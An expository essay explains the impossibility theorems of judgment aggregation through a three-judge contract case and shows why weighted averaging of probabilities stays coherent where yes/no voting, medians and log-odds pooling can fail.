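# How averaging probabilities escapes the impossibility theorems of judgment aggregation

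## Three judges voting yes or no: the impossibility theorem

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments on several logically connected propositions into a single set of group judgments. Courts, expert panels, boards and committees all have to do this. The field's best-known results are impossibility theorems. According to these theorems, when the members and the group can answer only yes or no, no procedure meets a short list of modest conditions for every possible pattern of opinion. The exception, on some versions of the list, is a procedure that lets one fixed member make every decision.

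A second field, probabilistic opinion pooling, deals with groups whose members state probabilities and whose joint answer may also be a probability. Conditions of nearly the same kind are easy to meet there, for instance by linear pooling, which makes the group's probability a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Research on pooling goes back to the 1960s and the formal theory of yes/no judgments to 2002. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, found that with few exceptions researchers in each field took no notice of the other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the paper that began the younger theory, deliberately left out degrees of confidence and treated a judgment as either on or off. Seeing what changes when probabilities replace votes requires knowing exactly what goes wrong with votes, which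 a court of three judges is enough to show.

### The court's vote

Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant owes damages if and only if a valid contract existed (proposition p) and the defendant broke it (proposition q), so liability depends on whether "p and q" is true. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the court has to judge. An agenda always contains the negations of its members, so this one consists of p, q, "p and q" and their negations.

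A *judgment set* is one person's yes/no answers on the agenda, or the group's. It can be written as a row of 1s and 0s, so (1,0,0) means yes to p, no to q and no to "p and q". A no to a proposition counts as a yes to its negation. Since no judge abstains, every set is *complete*. Of the eight possible rows, only four are *consistent*, meaning that all the answers could be true together: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The row (1,1,0), for example, is inconsistent because a judge who gave those answers would find that there was a contract and a breach, but that the defendant was not liable.

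Suppose the judges disagree as follows, and the court takes a majority vote on each proposition.

| | p (valid contract) | q (breach) | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority's verdicts contradict each other even though each judge's votes are consistent. Each judge has four consistent sets of votes to choose from, so three judges can produce 64 combinations. Six of these lead to this contradiction, one for each way of assigning these three rows to the judges.

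The inconsistency arises because the court's agenda contains a *minimal inconsistent set* of three propositions: p, q, and "not both" (short for the negation of "p and q"). Such a set is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any single member is removed. If the set had only two propositions, an odd-sized court could not accept both, because any two majorities share at least one judge, who would have to accept both. Three majorities need not all share a judge. Here judges 1 and 2 support p, judges 1 and 3 support q, and judges 2 and 3 support "not both", so no judge supports all three. Theorists call an agenda *non-simple* if it has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

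The example comes from the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. By Mongin's account, their "doctrinal paradox" first appeared in a 1992 paper of Kornhauser's and became central in their joint work a year later. The paradox is a clash between two ways of running a court. If the judges vote only on the outcome, the defendant above wins by two votes to one. If they vote separately on contract and breach and then apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. Voting on the outcome respects each judge's final view, while voting on the issues gives the court reasons for its ruling. In 2001 Pettit recast the problem as the "discursive dilemma", which any deliberating group may face, and moved the emphasis from the clash of methods to the contradiction within the group's own set of judgments. The formal theory follows Pettit and makes no distinction between premises and conclusions.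 Mongin regards this as a real loss where courts are concerned, since in law the premises are reasons for the conclusion.

### What one might ask of a rule

An *aggregation rule* is a function from the members' judgment sets to one group judgment. For three judges on this agenda, a rule assigns one of four consistent results to each of the 64 combinations of judgment sets, so there are 4<sup>64</sup> possible rules, roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The conditions that theorists impose sharply reduce this number.

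*Universal domain* means that the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgment sets. A court, for example, cannot refuse to decide because of how its judges disagree. The group's judgment must also be complete and consistent, whatever the members think.

*Anonymity* means that the result stays the same when members swap their judgments, so it matters how many judges find a breach, but not which ones.

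Under *independence*, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition. Voting on contract and breach and then deducing liability violates this condition. In the table, the court finds for p and for q, and hence for liability, although only judge 1 accepts "p and q". If judges 2 and 3 change their judgments to (0,0,0), the vote on "p and q" is still one to two, but p and q both lose their majorities and the court finds no liability. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives the usual defence of independence, that it stops whoever controls the agenda from changing a verdict by adding or withdrawing other propositions. The usual complaint is that it makes the group consider each proposition in isolation, even though the propositions are logically connected.

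*Systematicity* is independence plus the requirement that the group's verdict depend on the judges' votes in the same way for every proposition. It is called *neutrality* in the literature on probabilities. If the votes of judges 1 and 2 are enough to establish p, they are also enough to establish q and "not p". The clause about negations is important and easy to overlook.

For yes/no judgments, *consensus preservation* means that if every member accepts a proposition on the agenda, so does the group. For probabilities, it means that if every member is certain of a proposition on the agenda, so is the group. A *dictatorship* is a rule under which the group's judgment is always that of one fixed member. Majority voting among three judges is not a dictatorship, and it satisfies everything on this list except that its result is sometimes inconsistent.

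### List and Pettit's theorem and its proof

The theorem of 2002 concerns any group of two or more members and any agenda that contains at least p, q, "p and q" and their negations:

No aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always returns a complete and consistent group judgment.

In their own statement of the theorem, List and Pettit also require the group's set to be deductively closed, meaning that it includes every proposition on the agenda that it entails. They need this because they use "consistent" to rule out only accepting a proposition together with its negation. In the full sense of consistency used here, any complete and consistent set is already deductively closed.

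For three judges, we can check the theorem by listing the candidate rules. Systematicity and anonymity together mean that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it, and in the same way for every proposition. If k judges support p, then 3 − k support "not p", and the court must accept exactly one of the two. So its answer for zero supporters determines its answer for three, and its answer for one determines its answer for two. These two yes-or-no choices leave only four rules. The last column shows what each rule yields for the three judges in the first table, where p and q have two supporters each and "p and q" has one.

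| Court accepts a proposition with | 0 supporters | 1 | 2 | 3 | Result on p, q, "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | no | no | yes | yes | (1,1,0) |
| Minority rule | yes | yes | no | no | (0,0,1) |
| Odd-number rule | no | yes | no | yes | (0,0,1) |
| Even-number rule | yes | no | yes | no | (1,1,0) |

All four results are inconsistent, and the same pattern of opinion defeats every rule. Majority voting is therefore not the culprit.

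List's general proof, in the paper's appendix, extends this pattern to groups of any size. As before, two propositions with the same number of supporters must receive the same verdict.

If the number of members n is even, let half of them accept p and the other half accept "not p". The two propositions then have the same support. Accepting both is inconsistent, and rejecting both leaves the group's judgment incomplete.

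If n is odd, write it as n = 3 + 2d, where d is zero or a positive whole number. Let 1 + d members accept both p and q, one accept only p, one accept only q, and the remaining d accept neither. Then p has 2 + d supporters, the 1 + d who accept both and the one who accepts only p, and q has the same number. "Not both" also has 2 + d supporters, the two members who accept just one proposition and the d who accept neither. So the group must either accept all three of p, q and "not both" or reject all three. If it accepts all three, its judgment is inconsistent. If it rejects all three, then by completeness it must accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which are also inconsistent.

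For an even-sized group, the argument relies only on an unbroken tie. The theorem as a whole does not depend on ties, as List and Pettit point out, because it also covers odd-sized groups, in which complete and consistent members can never tie. The proof never uses consensus preservation, so the theorem applies even to rules that override unanimous opinion, such as the minority rule.

Since the requirements cannot all hold, a group has to give one up, and List and Pettit considered the options. The group can narrow the domain. If the members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand to one side of its opponents, then the majority in an odd-sized group agrees with the middle member on everything, and is as consistent as that member. The three judges above cannot be ordered this way, because in any order some proposition's supporters stand on both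 sides of its opponents or between them. The group can also give up anonymity and appoint an authority, or give up systematicity and vote on the premises only. Or it can give up completeness and speak only where support is overwhelming, though many real groups would then risk "a state of suspended animation". List and Pettit also mention, but dismiss, tolerating inconsistency and ignoring the consequences of what one has accepted. All of these options keep the yes/no format, and none lets the group answer with numbers.

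Weakening anonymity does not help much. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved in 2006 that on an agenda with p, q and "p and q", the only systematic rules with complete and consistent results are dictatorships. Mongin presents this as the improved form of the theorem. With three judges, there are sixteen systematic rules that always accept exactly one of a proposition and its negation. Only three of them never lead to a contradiction, and each of those three always follows the votes of one particular judge.

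That leaves systematicity as the condition to question. Mongin says it is technically convenient but has no normative standing. There is no obvious reason why a court should need the same support to find a breach as to find that there was none. Criminal courts, for example, do not treat guilt and innocence alike. The natural next step was to ask how much of the impossibility remains when systematicity is weakened to independence.

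### The Arrow-type theorem

It depends on the agenda. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, independently proved the following:

If an agenda is path-connected and even-number-negatable, then every aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, independence and consensus preservation and always returns a complete, consistent group judgment is a dictatorship.

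This family of results is named after Kenneth Arrow's theorem on rankings, which Dietrich and List recover as a special case for rankings without ties. Dokow and Holzman also proved a converse for finite agendas of contingent propositions, which are neither certainly true nor certainly false. If either agenda condition fails, any group of three or more has a non-dictatorial rule that meets all the requirements.

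An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments links any contingent proposition on it to any other. A proposition *a* *conditionally entails* a proposition *b* if *a* and some other propositions from the agenda together entail *b*, where these other propositions are consistent with *a* and also consistent with the negation of *b*. The consistency conditions ensure that the other propositions don't rule out *a* or entail *b* by themselves. For example, *p* conditionally entails "*p* and *q*", with *q* as the other proposition.

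Such chains matter because a coalition that can decide one proposition can also decide those that follow it in the chain. Say that a coalition *carries* a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly the members of that coalition do. Suppose a coalition carries a, and a conditionally entails b. Suppose also that everyone accepts the helpers, the coalition accepts both a and b, and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts the helpers by consensus preservation and accepts a because the coalition carries it, so to be consistent it must also accept b. By independence, the coalition therefore carries b. If chains lead from every proposition to every other, the same coalitions carry every proposition. Independence then implies systematicity, given the other conditions, so objecting to systematicity alone no longer avoids the impossibility.

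On the court's agenda, chains of conditional entailments do not connect every proposition to every other. The agenda's minimal inconsistent sets yield ten conditional entailments, written here as arrows, with "both" standing for "p and q".

| Minimal inconsistent set | Conditional entailments |
|---|---|
| "not p", "both" | not p → not both; both → p |
| "not q", "both" | not q → not both; both → q |
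| p, q, "not both" | p → not q; p → both; q → not p; q → both; not both → not p; not both → not q |

No arrow leads from a negated proposition to an unnegated one. A path from "not p" can reach "not both" and "not q", but never p. The agenda is therefore not path-connected, and Dokow and Holzman use it as their first example of how the condition can fail.

### A rule that works for the court

The missing arrows allow a familiar procedure. The court accepts each of p, q and "p and q" only when all the judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation.

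This unanimity rule always gives a consistent result. All judges accept "p and q" exactly when all accept p and all accept q, so the court accepts the conjunction exactly when it accepts both parts. The rule is complete by construction, and it is independent because the court looks at one proposition at a time. It is anonymous, since the result depends only on whether anyone dissents. It preserves consensus on positive propositions and also on negations, since if all the judges accept "not p", nobody accepts p and the court accepts "not p". No judge is a dictator, since a lone judge who accepts p cannot make the court accept it.

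It violates systematicity. In the case from the first table, the court returns (0,0,0), so it rejects p but accepts "not both", even though each has the support of two judges. Establishing one of the positive propositions takes all three judges, while denying it takes only one. This matches the direction of the arrows, along which power over p can spread to the negations but not back.

One may well dislike this rule, because the court declares that there was no valid contract even when two of its three judges believe there was, and each additional judge makes a finding of liability harder to reach. Mongin reports that Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe studied the family it belongs to, called oligarchies with default, in which a fixed set of members decides when they agree and a default answer applies when they do not. Here the set is the whole court and the default is no. That default makes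 some sense for a body that imposes burdens on people, but for the theory it matters only that the rule exists.

The court's unanimity rule differs from the procedure of giving no answer whenever the judges disagree. With the same three judgment sets, that procedure gives no answer on p, q or "p and q". List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply it to competing interpretations of vague sentences instead of judges. They show that, on an agenda closed under "not" and "and" with more than one contingent proposition-negation pair, it is the only rule that satisfies universal domain, independence and consensus preservation, accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted, and gives each interpretation some influence in some case. However, it can leave questions unanswered. The court's unanimity rule always gives an answer, but it depends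 on the court's agenda being small.

### One more question for the court

Suppose the judges must also rule on the costs of the case, which the defendant bears when at least one of p and q holds. This adds "p or q" and its negation to the agenda. The unanimity rule now fails for the same three judges. All of them accept "p or q", so the court accepts it. No other positive proposition has unanimous support, so the court denies p and denies q, which contradicts its acceptance of "p or q".

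The new proposition supplies the missing entailments. Given "p or q", "not p" entails q, and "not q" entails p. These links from negated to unnegated propositions make the agenda path-connected, so by the Arrow-type theorem only dictatorships satisfy the conditions. The agenda is small enough to prove this directly.

Suppose exactly the members of a coalition C accept p, and everyone accepts q. Then exactly the members of C accept "p and q". The group accepts q by consensus preservation, so it accepts "p and q" if and only if it accepts p. Hence C carries p if and only if it carries "p and q". The same argument with p and q exchanged shows that C carries q if and only if it carries "p and q", so we can speak of coalitions that carry without naming the proposition.

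Next, let the members of C accept p and the members of another coalition D accept q. The members in both C and D are exactly those who accept "p and q". If C and D both carry, the group accepts p and accepts q, so it also accepts "p and q". The overlap of C and D therefore carries as well.

The argument so far uses only the court's original agenda, and the unanimity rule passes both steps, with the whole bench as its only carrying coalition. The next step uses the addition to the agenda. Suppose the members of C accept p and reject q, and everyone else accepts q and rejects p. All members then accept "p or q" and "not both". By consensus preservation the group does too, so it must accept exactly one of p and q. Therefore either C or the rest of the group carries, but not both. Under the unanimity rule neither would, so the rule fails here.

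By the argument about overlaps, the intersection of all the carrying coalitions also carries. It cannot be empty, because the group rejects a proposition that nobody accepts. So some member, call her Ann, belongs to every carrying coalition. Whenever Ann accepts p, the opponents of p form a coalition without her, which does not carry, so the supporters carry and the group accepts p. Whenever she rejects p, the supporters form a coalition without her, so they do not carry and the group rejects p. The same holds for q, and consistency determines the group's remaining judgments, so Ann is a dictator.

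Dietrich and List's proof for the general case follows the same steps: path-connectedness makes the carrying coalitions the same for all propositions, overlaps of carrying coalitions are also carrying coalitions, and the intersection of them all contains a dictator. Mongin shows that the Arrow-type theorem also applies to the court's agenda when the judges vote on the legal doctrine itself, that is, on whether the defendant is liable if and only if p and q hold, because the agenda then becomes path-connected. The theorem does not apply when the judges take the law as given, which he considers a realistic case. According to a lemma in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023), every non-trivial algebra, an agenda closed under "not", "and" and "or", meets both conditions of the theorem, and any path-connected agenda is also non-simple.

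### Even-number negation and a curious exception

The other agenda condition excludes agendas with a rare structure. It requires the agenda to be *even-number-negatable*, meaning that it has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates some even number of its members. The court's agenda qualifies because p, q and "not both" form such a set. Negating p and q gives "not p", "not q" and "not both", which are consistent. The agenda with "p or q" also qualifies because it contains the same set.

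The agenda consisting of p, q, "p if and only if q" and their negations fails the test. Its consistent rows are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the rows with an odd number of 1s. Negating two entries in an inconsistent row leaves the number of 1s even, so the row stays inconsistent. The agenda is still path-connected, because any two of the three answers determine the third. The odd-number rule from the second table is a non-dictatorial rule that works for three judges on this agenda. If the judges' rows are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), two accept p, two accept q and one accepts the biconditional, so the rule gives the group the consistent row (0,0,1). Majority voting would give the inconsistent row (1,1,0).

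The odd-number rule is anonymous and systematic, so on this agenda three judges can meet all of List and Pettit's conditions. Their impossibility result therefore depends on the "and" in their own agenda. Nobody would want to use the odd-number rule, though, because a proposition with one supporter passes but fails if a second judge comes to support it. Dokow and Holzman proved that on path-connected agendas of this type all the permitted rules are of the odd-number kind, and they describe the escape as narrow and unattractive. Nehring and Puppe had already shown that if extra support must never harm a proposition, path-connectedness alone is enough for dictatorship.

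Later work has tested how much the result depends on its remaining assumptions. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that need not preserve consensus. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) study agendas that contain no "and" or "or" and are built by repeatedly putting "necessarily" in front of a single sentence. For certain circular arrangements of possible worlds, the resulting propositions are so tightly connected that, again, only dictatorships both preserve consensus and treat acceptance and rejection equally.

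Whether yes/no voting is possible thus depends on both the conditions and the agenda. On the court's three propositions and their negations, anonymity and systematicity together make it impossible, while independence and consensus preservation do not, because the unanimity rule satisfies them. Any comparison with probabilities must therefore use the same conditions and the same agenda. A way of combining probabilities that is only independent and consensus-preserving on the court's agenda achieves nothing that voting cannot. It achieves something new only if it is also systematic, or if it still meets those two conditions when the judges must also rule on "p or q".

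## The same judges giving probabilities: why averaging stays coherent

Suppose the three judges now state how probable they find each proposition instead of voting. A *probability assignment* gives every proposition on the agenda a number from 0 to 1. We again write it as a row, so (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) means 0.8 for p (there was a valid contract), 0.7 for q (the defendant broke it) and 0.6 for "p and q". The row can leave out negations because the probability of a negation is 1 minus the probability of the proposition it negates.

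The logical links between the propositions restrict these numbers, much as they restrict votes. An assignment is *coherent* if it extends to a probability function over all the possibilities. The court faces four possibilities, and the three numbers determine how probable each of them is.

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| p and q both hold | P(p and q) |
| only p holds | P(p) − P(p and q) |
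| only q holds | P(q) − P(p and q) |
| neither holds | 1 − P(p) − P(q) + P(p and q) |

The four entries add up to 1 whatever the three numbers are, so the only thing that can go wrong is that one of them is negative. The assignment is therefore coherent exactly when P(p and q) is

- at most the smaller of P(p) and P(q), and
- at least 0 and at least P(p) + P(q) − 1.

A judge who gives 0.8 to p and 0.7 to q, for example, can give "p and q" any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. It can't be lower than 0.5 because p is false with probability 0.2 and q with probability 0.3, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.5.

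Each row of three numbers is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The points that satisfy the bounds form a tetrahedron, a solid with four flat faces and the corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). These corners are the court's four consistent judgment sets. The cube's other four corners are the inconsistent rows, including the majority's (1,1,0), and lie outside the tetrahedron. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, draw the same solid for the propositions "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". The tetrahedron fills a sixth of the cube, so coherence rules out most of the rows a group could give.

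### Weighted averages of coherent assignments

Linear pooling gives each judge a fixed weight. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the group's probability for any proposition A on the agenda is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + w₃P₃(A).

On the court's agenda, we can check coherence one bound at a time. If every judge gives "p and q" at most the probability they give p, then multiplying each judge's inequality by that judge's weight and adding the results gives the same inequality for the group. The same steps work for the other bounds, including the lower bound, P(p) + P(q) − 1, where the 1 is unchanged because the weights add up to 1.

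A more general argument covers any agenda and any number of members. Each member's assignment is coherent, so it extends to a probability function over all the possibilities. The weighted average of these functions is never negative, gives the whole set of possibilities probability 1, and adds up correctly over mutually exclusive propositions, because each member's function does. The average is therefore also a probability function. It matches the group's numbers on the agenda, so those numbers are coherent.

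A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues use this term to state the result in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*: the coherent forecasts for any list of events form a convex set. The consistent yes/no judgments do not, because the midpoint of (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) is (½, ½, 0), which is not a row of yeses and noes. It is still a sensible opinion for someone who is sure that exactly one of p and q holds but has no idea which.

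According to a lemma that Hess and Levine take from earlier work, a probability assignment is coherent if and only if it is a weighted average of the consistent yes/no rows. Allowing probabilities therefore adds only the points between those rows.

Here are three judges who are sure of nothing, and the court's average with equal weights.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
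| Judge 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Judge 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The court's probability for "p and q" can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and the average is 0.4. The underlying probabilities are 0.4 for both, 0.3 for p alone, 0.2 for q alone and 0.1 for neither. Unequal weights also give a coherent result. For example, if judge 1 has half the weight and the others a quarter each, the court's row is (0.725, 0.625, 0.45).

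If these judges had to answer yes or no, and each said yes to whatever they found more likely than not, they would return the rows (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the same votes that produced the paradox. Averaging their probabilities avoids the paradox as long as nobody rounds the court's numbers afterwards. Rounding 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 gives (1,1,0) again.

Unlike the unanimity rule, averaging is systematic, since it applies the same formula to every proposition, including negations. The average of the judges' values for "not p" is 1 minus the average of their values for p. Averaging also stays coherent when "p or q" is added, which the unanimity rule did not. The probability of "p or q" is always P(p) + P(q) − P(p and q), so the judges in the table must give it 0.9, 0.95 and 0.85. Their average is 0.9, and the formula gives the same value when applied to the court's averages. With equal weights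 the rule is anonymous, and it is a dictatorship only if one judge has all the weight.

### The profile that defeated every voting rule

One step in the proof of List and Pettit's theorem fails when judges give probabilities. In the proof's profile for odd-sized groups of 3 + 2d members, p, q and "not both" each have 2 + d supporters, so a voting group had to accept all three or reject all three.

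With probabilities, anonymity and systematicity still require the group to give the three propositions the same value x, but x need not be 0 or 1. The probability of "p and q" is then 1 − x. Coherence requires 1 − x to be at most x, so x is at least 1/2. It also requires 1 − x to be at least 2x − 1, so x is at most 2/3. Every value from 1/2 to 2/3 is coherent. A voting court can only assign 0 or 1, and both are outside this range.

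The probabilities of p, q and "not both" can add up to at most 2, because at most two of the three can be true together. Giving each a probability of 2/3 meets that limit, but a yes to all three would count as 3 and exceed it.

The equal-weight average gives each of the three propositions a probability equal to the share of members who support it, (2 + d)/(3 + 2d). This is 2/3 for three judges, 3/5 for five and 4/7 for seven, and it falls towards 1/2 as the group grows, without reaching it. The value for three judges is at the edge of the permitted range and the values for larger groups are inside it, so the average is coherent at every size. The court's row is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which gives zero probability to the case where neither p nor q holds, and no judge believed in that case.

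The even-sized case is easier still, because when the members are evenly split on p, the group can give p and "not p" a probability of 1/2 each.

### More kinds of input or more kinds of answer?

Replacing votes with probabilities changes both what the members may submit and what the group may answer. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the possibility of non-dictatorial aggregation to the first change, which extends the domain of the rule to probabilistic individual attitudes.

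This can't be the whole explanation, because a larger domain of inputs can never by itself turn an impossibility into a possibility. Extending the domain adds cases without removing any. A judge who votes (1,0,0) has a coherent probability assignment that happens to contain only certainties, so every profile of votes from the old problem is still a possible input, including the profile just discussed. Universal domain is therefore a stronger condition than before, and any rule that meets the other conditions on the larger domain also meets them on the smaller one. In Gordienko and colleagues' model, the members and the group share one set of possible assignments, so allowing more inputs also gives the group more options, and those extra options are what help.

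The table separates the two changes. It shows whether any rule for three judges on the court's agenda can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always giving a coherent result.

| | Group answers yes or no | Group answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote yes or no | No, by List and Pettit's theorem | Yes: the share of members who accept each proposition |
| Members state probabilities | No, because profiles of votes are among the inputs | Yes: the equal-weight average |

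Whether the court can stay coherent depends on what it returns (the columns), not on what the judges submit (the rows). In the lower left cell, the judges submit probabilities and the court returns verdicts. A rule that worked for all probabilistic profiles would also work when every probability is 0 or 1, and the theorem excludes such a rule. A court that collects probabilities but must return verdicts therefore faces the same impossibility as one that collects votes. In the upper right cell, the judges vote as before, and the court restores coherence just by reporting the proportions.

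Mixed cases can also arise in practice. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes one in which an agenda setter wants Boolean judgments, true or false, on a list of issues, while the sources of information supply statements about how likely things are.

The members' probabilities are still useful because they record how sure each judge is. A share of votes counts a yes from a judge who is 51 percent sure the same as a yes from one who is certain. For the three uncertain judges from the earlier table, averaging votes gives (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), while averaging probabilities gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.4). Both results are coherent, which is possible because the group can answer with probabilities instead of only yes or no, but the second contains more information about what the judges think.

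### What happens to a weighted average of votes

The same comparison explains how nearly identical conditions can lead to a mild result for probabilities and a harsh one for votes. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) treat a complete and consistent judgment set as a probability assignment whose values are all 0 or 1, which puts both problems in one framework. A voting rule is then a pooling rule whose inputs and output are all assignments of this kind, so we can ask which voting rules are linear.

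If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a weighted average always gives a yes or a no only when it is a dictatorship. Suppose a member with a weight w strictly between 0 and 1 accepts p and all the others reject it. The weighted average for p is then w, which is neither a yes nor a no. Every weight must therefore be 0 or 1, and since the weights add up to 1, one member has all the weight. A court with equal weights could answer only those questions on which its judges are unanimous.

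Dietrich and List show that, for large classes of agendas, independence and suitable versions of consensus preservation make a rule linear, whether the judges give probabilities or yes/no verdicts. With probabilities, a linear rule can weight the judges in many ways, but with verdicts it must give all the weight to one judge, who becomes a dictator. On this view, the impossibility arises because the conditions require a compromise between the judges that yes/no verdicts can't express, not because voting is especially unfair.

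One could object that this explanation assumes averaging is the natural form of compromise and then faults voting for not being averaging. Majority voting is also a compromise, and it gives a yes or no on every proposition. But those answers can be inconsistent with one another, and some ways of combining probabilities can have the same problem.

### Numbers alone do not guarantee coherence

A court could take the median of its judges' probabilities for each proposition. With three judges, the median is the middle value. It has some appeal, since one judge with an extreme opinion cannot move it far. For an odd number of judges, it is also anonymous and systematic, and it preserves consensus.

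In the paradox, the votes on p are 1, 1 and 0, so the median is 1. The votes on q are 1, 0 and 1, so the median is also 1. The votes on "p and q" are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0. The court's row is therefore (1,1,0), the same inconsistent result as majority voting, because the median of an odd number of 0s and 1s is always the majority's answer.

The problem remains when the judges are less certain. In the table of uncertain judges, the medians are 0.8 for p, 0.7 for q and 0.35 for "p and q". Given the first two figures, coherence requires a probability of at least 0.5 for "p and q". The medians therefore lie outside the tetrahedron, even though every judge is coherent and the group can choose from the full range of probabilities.

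Another popular method averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. The odds of an event with probability x are x/(1 − x), so a probability of 1/4 means odds of 1 to 3. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds for each event gives probabilities of about 32.47 percent, which add up to 97.4 percent instead of 100. Averaging the probabilities gives one third for each event, which adds up to 100 percent.

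Scaling up the log-odds figures until they add to 100 percent makes them coherent, but it violates independence, because the group's probability for the first event then depends on what the experts think of the other two. More generally, Dietrich and List point out that a non-linear formula applied to each proposition separately is not guaranteed to produce a coherent assignment. Whether some non-linear formula works depends on the agenda.

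### Is the average a dictatorship by lottery?

An average can also be read as a chance in a random draw. If we draw one of the three judges from the paradox at random, the chance that this judge accepts p is 2/3, the chance for q is also 2/3, and the chance for "p and q" is 1/3, which are the court's averages. If the judges have probabilities instead of firm votes, we draw a judge and then draw one of the four possibilities according to that judge's probabilities. In the earlier example, the chance of drawing a possibility in which p holds is 0.7, which is again the average. Unequal weights correspond to unequal chances of drawing each judge.

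Intuitively, averaging preserves coherence because every draw in the lottery ends in a complete and consistent row, so the chances of different events cannot contradict one another. The median corresponds to no such lottery, since it may take one judge's probability for contract, another's for breach and a third's for liability.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes linear pooling as equivalent to a random dictatorship, which selects each member's belief with a probability equal to that member's weight. If so, averaging may still involve a dictator, but one chosen at random.

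Averaging is not a dictatorship as the impossibility theorems define it. No judge holds the court's probabilities of (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and under equal weights any judge who raises a probability by 0.3 raises the court's by 0.1. The court's probabilities equal the chances in an imagined lottery, but nobody has to hold the lottery, just as someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 does not have to roll a die before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

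The suspicion is justified when a group acts by drawing one member at random to decide. That person then makes the decision alone, even if everyone had the same chance of being drawn. Lee and colleagues have such cases in mind. They model a neural network as a collection of agents whose combined probabilities determine what the network does, and they object to linear pooling because one agent with goals sharply opposed to the others' can do great damage if selected. A court that drew a judge this way would always return a consistent verdict, but in the case from the paradox it would find the defendant liable one time in three, against the view of two judges. A court that only reports its probabilities avoids this risk, but it hasn't decided the case.

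### When the members are incoherent themselves

The convexity argument assumes that every member is coherent, but people often are not. *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, by Osherson, Lane and colleagues, reports an experiment in which college undergraduates estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events, and none gave a coherent set of answers. A well-known form of incoherence is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "p and q" as more probable than q alone.

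Gordienko and colleagues illustrate their model with the invented opinions of three people on population ageing (a), immigration policy (b) and tax revenue (c), but the second person's probabilities are incoherent. This person gives 0.5 to both b and "a and b", which leaves no probability for b without a. "b and c" should therefore be exactly as probable as all three together, but the figures are 0.25 and 0.15. Each conjunction respects the simple bounds when we compare it with its parts, so the incoherence appears only when we consider the numbers jointly. The mistake does not affect their theorems. The average of the three people's probabilities is still coherent, because the other two people's probabilities lie far enough inside the coherent region to make up for the second person's incoherence.

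That was luck, because one incoherent judge can make the panel's average incoherent. In an example from Predd and colleagues, Chris does this by giving q a probability of 0 but "p and q" a probability of 0.6.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chris | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest coherent assignment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

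The average makes the conjunction more than twice as probable as one of its parts. Missing answers can have the same effect even if every judge is coherent. In a second example from Predd and colleagues, Alice gives 0.75 to p and 0.20 to q, Bob gives 0.60 to p and 0.40 to "p and q", and Chris gives 0 to both q and "p and q". Averaging the available figures gives 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q". The proof of convexity requires the same weights for every proposition, but here each proposition's average comes from a different set of people.

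Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a remedy for both problems. Their method takes all the probabilities the panel has stated and finds the coherent assignment with the smallest sum of squared differences from them. They call this the coherent approximation principle. In the table, q and "p and q" both move to 0.185, halfway between 0.10 and 0.27, and p does not change. Geometrically, the method moves the panel's point from outside the tetrahedron to the nearest point of the solid. There is only one such point because the solid is convex.

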